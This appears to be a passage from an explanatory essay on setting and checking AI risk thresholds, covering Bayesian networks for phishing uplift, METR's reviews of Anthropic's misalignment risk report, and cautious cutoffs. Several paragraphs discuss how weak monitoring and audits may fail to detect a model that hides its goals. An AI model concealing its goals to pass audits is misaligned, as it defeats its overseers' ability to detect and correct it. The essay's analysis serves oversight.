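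A small invented network has two variables, whether a message is of expert quality and whether the recipient clicks. Recipients click on 54 percent of expert-quality messages and 12 percent of others. One expert looks at a model's benchmark scores and estimates that 30 percent of the messages criminals write with it would reach expert quality. The click rate is then 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 25 percent. Another expert sees the same scores and estimates 60 percent, which gives a click rate of about 37 percent. If the limit on the click rate is 30 percent, the model passes on the first estimate and fails on the second.

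The method still depends on judgment, but it shows exactly where the experts disagree. They could settle much of the dispute by collecting a sample of criminals' messages. The network can also include defences. If an email filter stops half of all messages, the second expert's figure falls to about 19 percent, below the limit, even though the model is just as capable.

Real networks would draw on benchmarks, attempts to misuse the model, reports of actual attacks and historical data. Experts would estimate what these sources don't cover, and Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. For example, an estimate of 30 percent that counts as 20 observations equals 6 successes in 20. If researchers then observe 40 successes in 80 real cases, the combined figure is 46 in 100. A more confident expert's estimate counts as more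 observations, so changing it takes more data.

Experts also choose the variables and the arrows, and those choices are harder to correct with data. If they leave out an important route to harm, evidence about the other routes won't reveal it. Historical data need interpretation too. One industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but someone has to estimate how much of the increase was due to AI. Companies that sell protection against phishing may also exaggerate the increase.

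Jackson and colleagues argue that such networks avoid false precision because they represent each quantity as a range of possible values, weighted by likelihood. This is better than a single score, but a calculated probability can still look more scientific than the guesses behind it, especially for dangers without a record of past cases. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a dataset of intolerable AI risks to validate a network against, and that society should decide how much risk is intolerable. A network that began with phishing data would probably be much more reliable than one about new biological weapons.

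### Checking an argument made in words

When a company makes its case in prose, outsiders can review the argument. METR did this for Anthropic's August 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

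Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review showed that a conclusion can be right even when much of the argument for it is weak. This matters for the next model, because reviewers cannot keep relying on limited capability for reassurance as models improve. From a test with a pass mark, the reviewers would have learned only that the model was below it. Jurkovic and colleagues could also compare the internal report with the public one. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would think.

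Reviewers can find simpler mistakes too. In its May review of Anthropic's previous report on automated research, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR wrote that if it had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

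A reviewer who only reads an argument can't supply the experiment it lacks. After reading the system card for Claude Opus 4, the blogger nostalgebraist asked whether a card for a deceptive, misaligned model would have looked any different. Suppose that a safe model gets a clean audit result 95 percent of the time, and a model that hides its goals gets one 80 percent of the time. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model was hiding its goals should still think the chance is about 8.6 percent after a clean result, even if the audit took months and filled a hundred pages.

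More access helps evaluators. For its November work on automated research, METR saw extensive internal data and reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic had. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

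Outside evaluations don't always check a threshold either. In September, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, but noted that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in the company's policies. A reader who sees METR's name in a system card could easily assume that it had verified compliance.

### Ranges and cautious cutoffs

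Several compromises would keep some of the benefits of a number without overstating its precision. The simplest is to report each result as a range and act on the more worrying end. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed on METR's time-horizon estimates, but Opus 4.6 would have triggered a response. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was below METR's 40-hour level for concern, but its range extended far above that level.

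This rule gives a company a good reason to pay for better tests. A small, noisy test produces a wide range, which is more likely to include the limit and bring extra duties. If only the central estimate counts, the width of the range doesn't affect the company's duties. But a range usually reflects only chance in which tasks the testers chose. It doesn't account for the possibility that software tasks are a poor measure of research ability, so even a narrow range can be wrong.

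A company can also set the cutoff well below the level it fears. Kasirzadeh recommends a larger safety buffer, with developers treating a model as more dangerous even when they estimate a fairly low risk. How low depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If unnecessary safeguards cost *c* and missing safeguards cost *h*, it is worth acting once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds:

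*c* / (*c* + *h*)

If missing safeguards are 50 times as bad as unnecessary ones, the cutoff is about 2 percent. But most of the harm from an attack would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own losses might consider the two mistakes equally bad and wait until the probability reached 50 percent before adding safeguards. This is a reason for someone else to set the cutoff, or at least to check the estimates of harm used to set it.

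Very cautious cutoffs also produce false alarms, and if every new model triggers one, staff will start to treat the alarms as a formality. Such cutoffs therefore suit early warnings like Google DeepMind's, where the first response takes little effort, better than demanding duties. An easy first response would also weaken the incentive GovAI describes, because a company would lose little by admitting it was unsure.

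### Deciding early and explaining exceptions

A company can decide in advance both which follow-up tests to run and which safeguards will apply while results are ambiguous. For example, it might commit to applying the stronger safeguards immediately if the range includes the limit or if two main tests disagree, and to removing them only if the model scores clearly below the limit in the follow-up test.

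Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4, but it decided to do so after seeing the results. OpenAI had no rule for ambiguous results, and it resolved its two doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex in opposite ways. Such a rule would have made it treat both doubts the same way or explain why not.

Such a rule needs to cover cases where the follow-up tests are ambiguous too. The company could, for example, keep the safeguards and set a date for another review. It also needs to be able to replace tests that have become too easy. It could allow replacements only before anyone has run the old test on the new model, so that nobody can drop a test because they dislike the score.

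Finally, a company could let its leaders override a number as long as they publish their reasons. Britain's governance code for listed companies works roughly this way, under the principle "comply or explain". For AI developers, a useful explanation would acknowledge the override, give the evidence for it, and name a result that would have reversed the decision. xAI gave reasons for releasing its coding model but never acknowledged that it was making an exception to its limit.

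Companies should also explain why they remove a number. In 2023, OpenAI's first framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber operations. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues write that the reason is unknown. The company may have found the doubling impossible to measure, or it may have expected its models to reach that threshold soon.

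Published explanations would also let readers compare a company's reasons over time. If a company dismisses a high score because the test had no active defenders, readers can ask whether it added them before testing the next model. Companies should also publish an explanation when they are stricter than their number requires, as Anthropic was with Opus 4. Anthropic explained that it considered the result too close to the limit, which showed outsiders how little weight it put on the exact figure.
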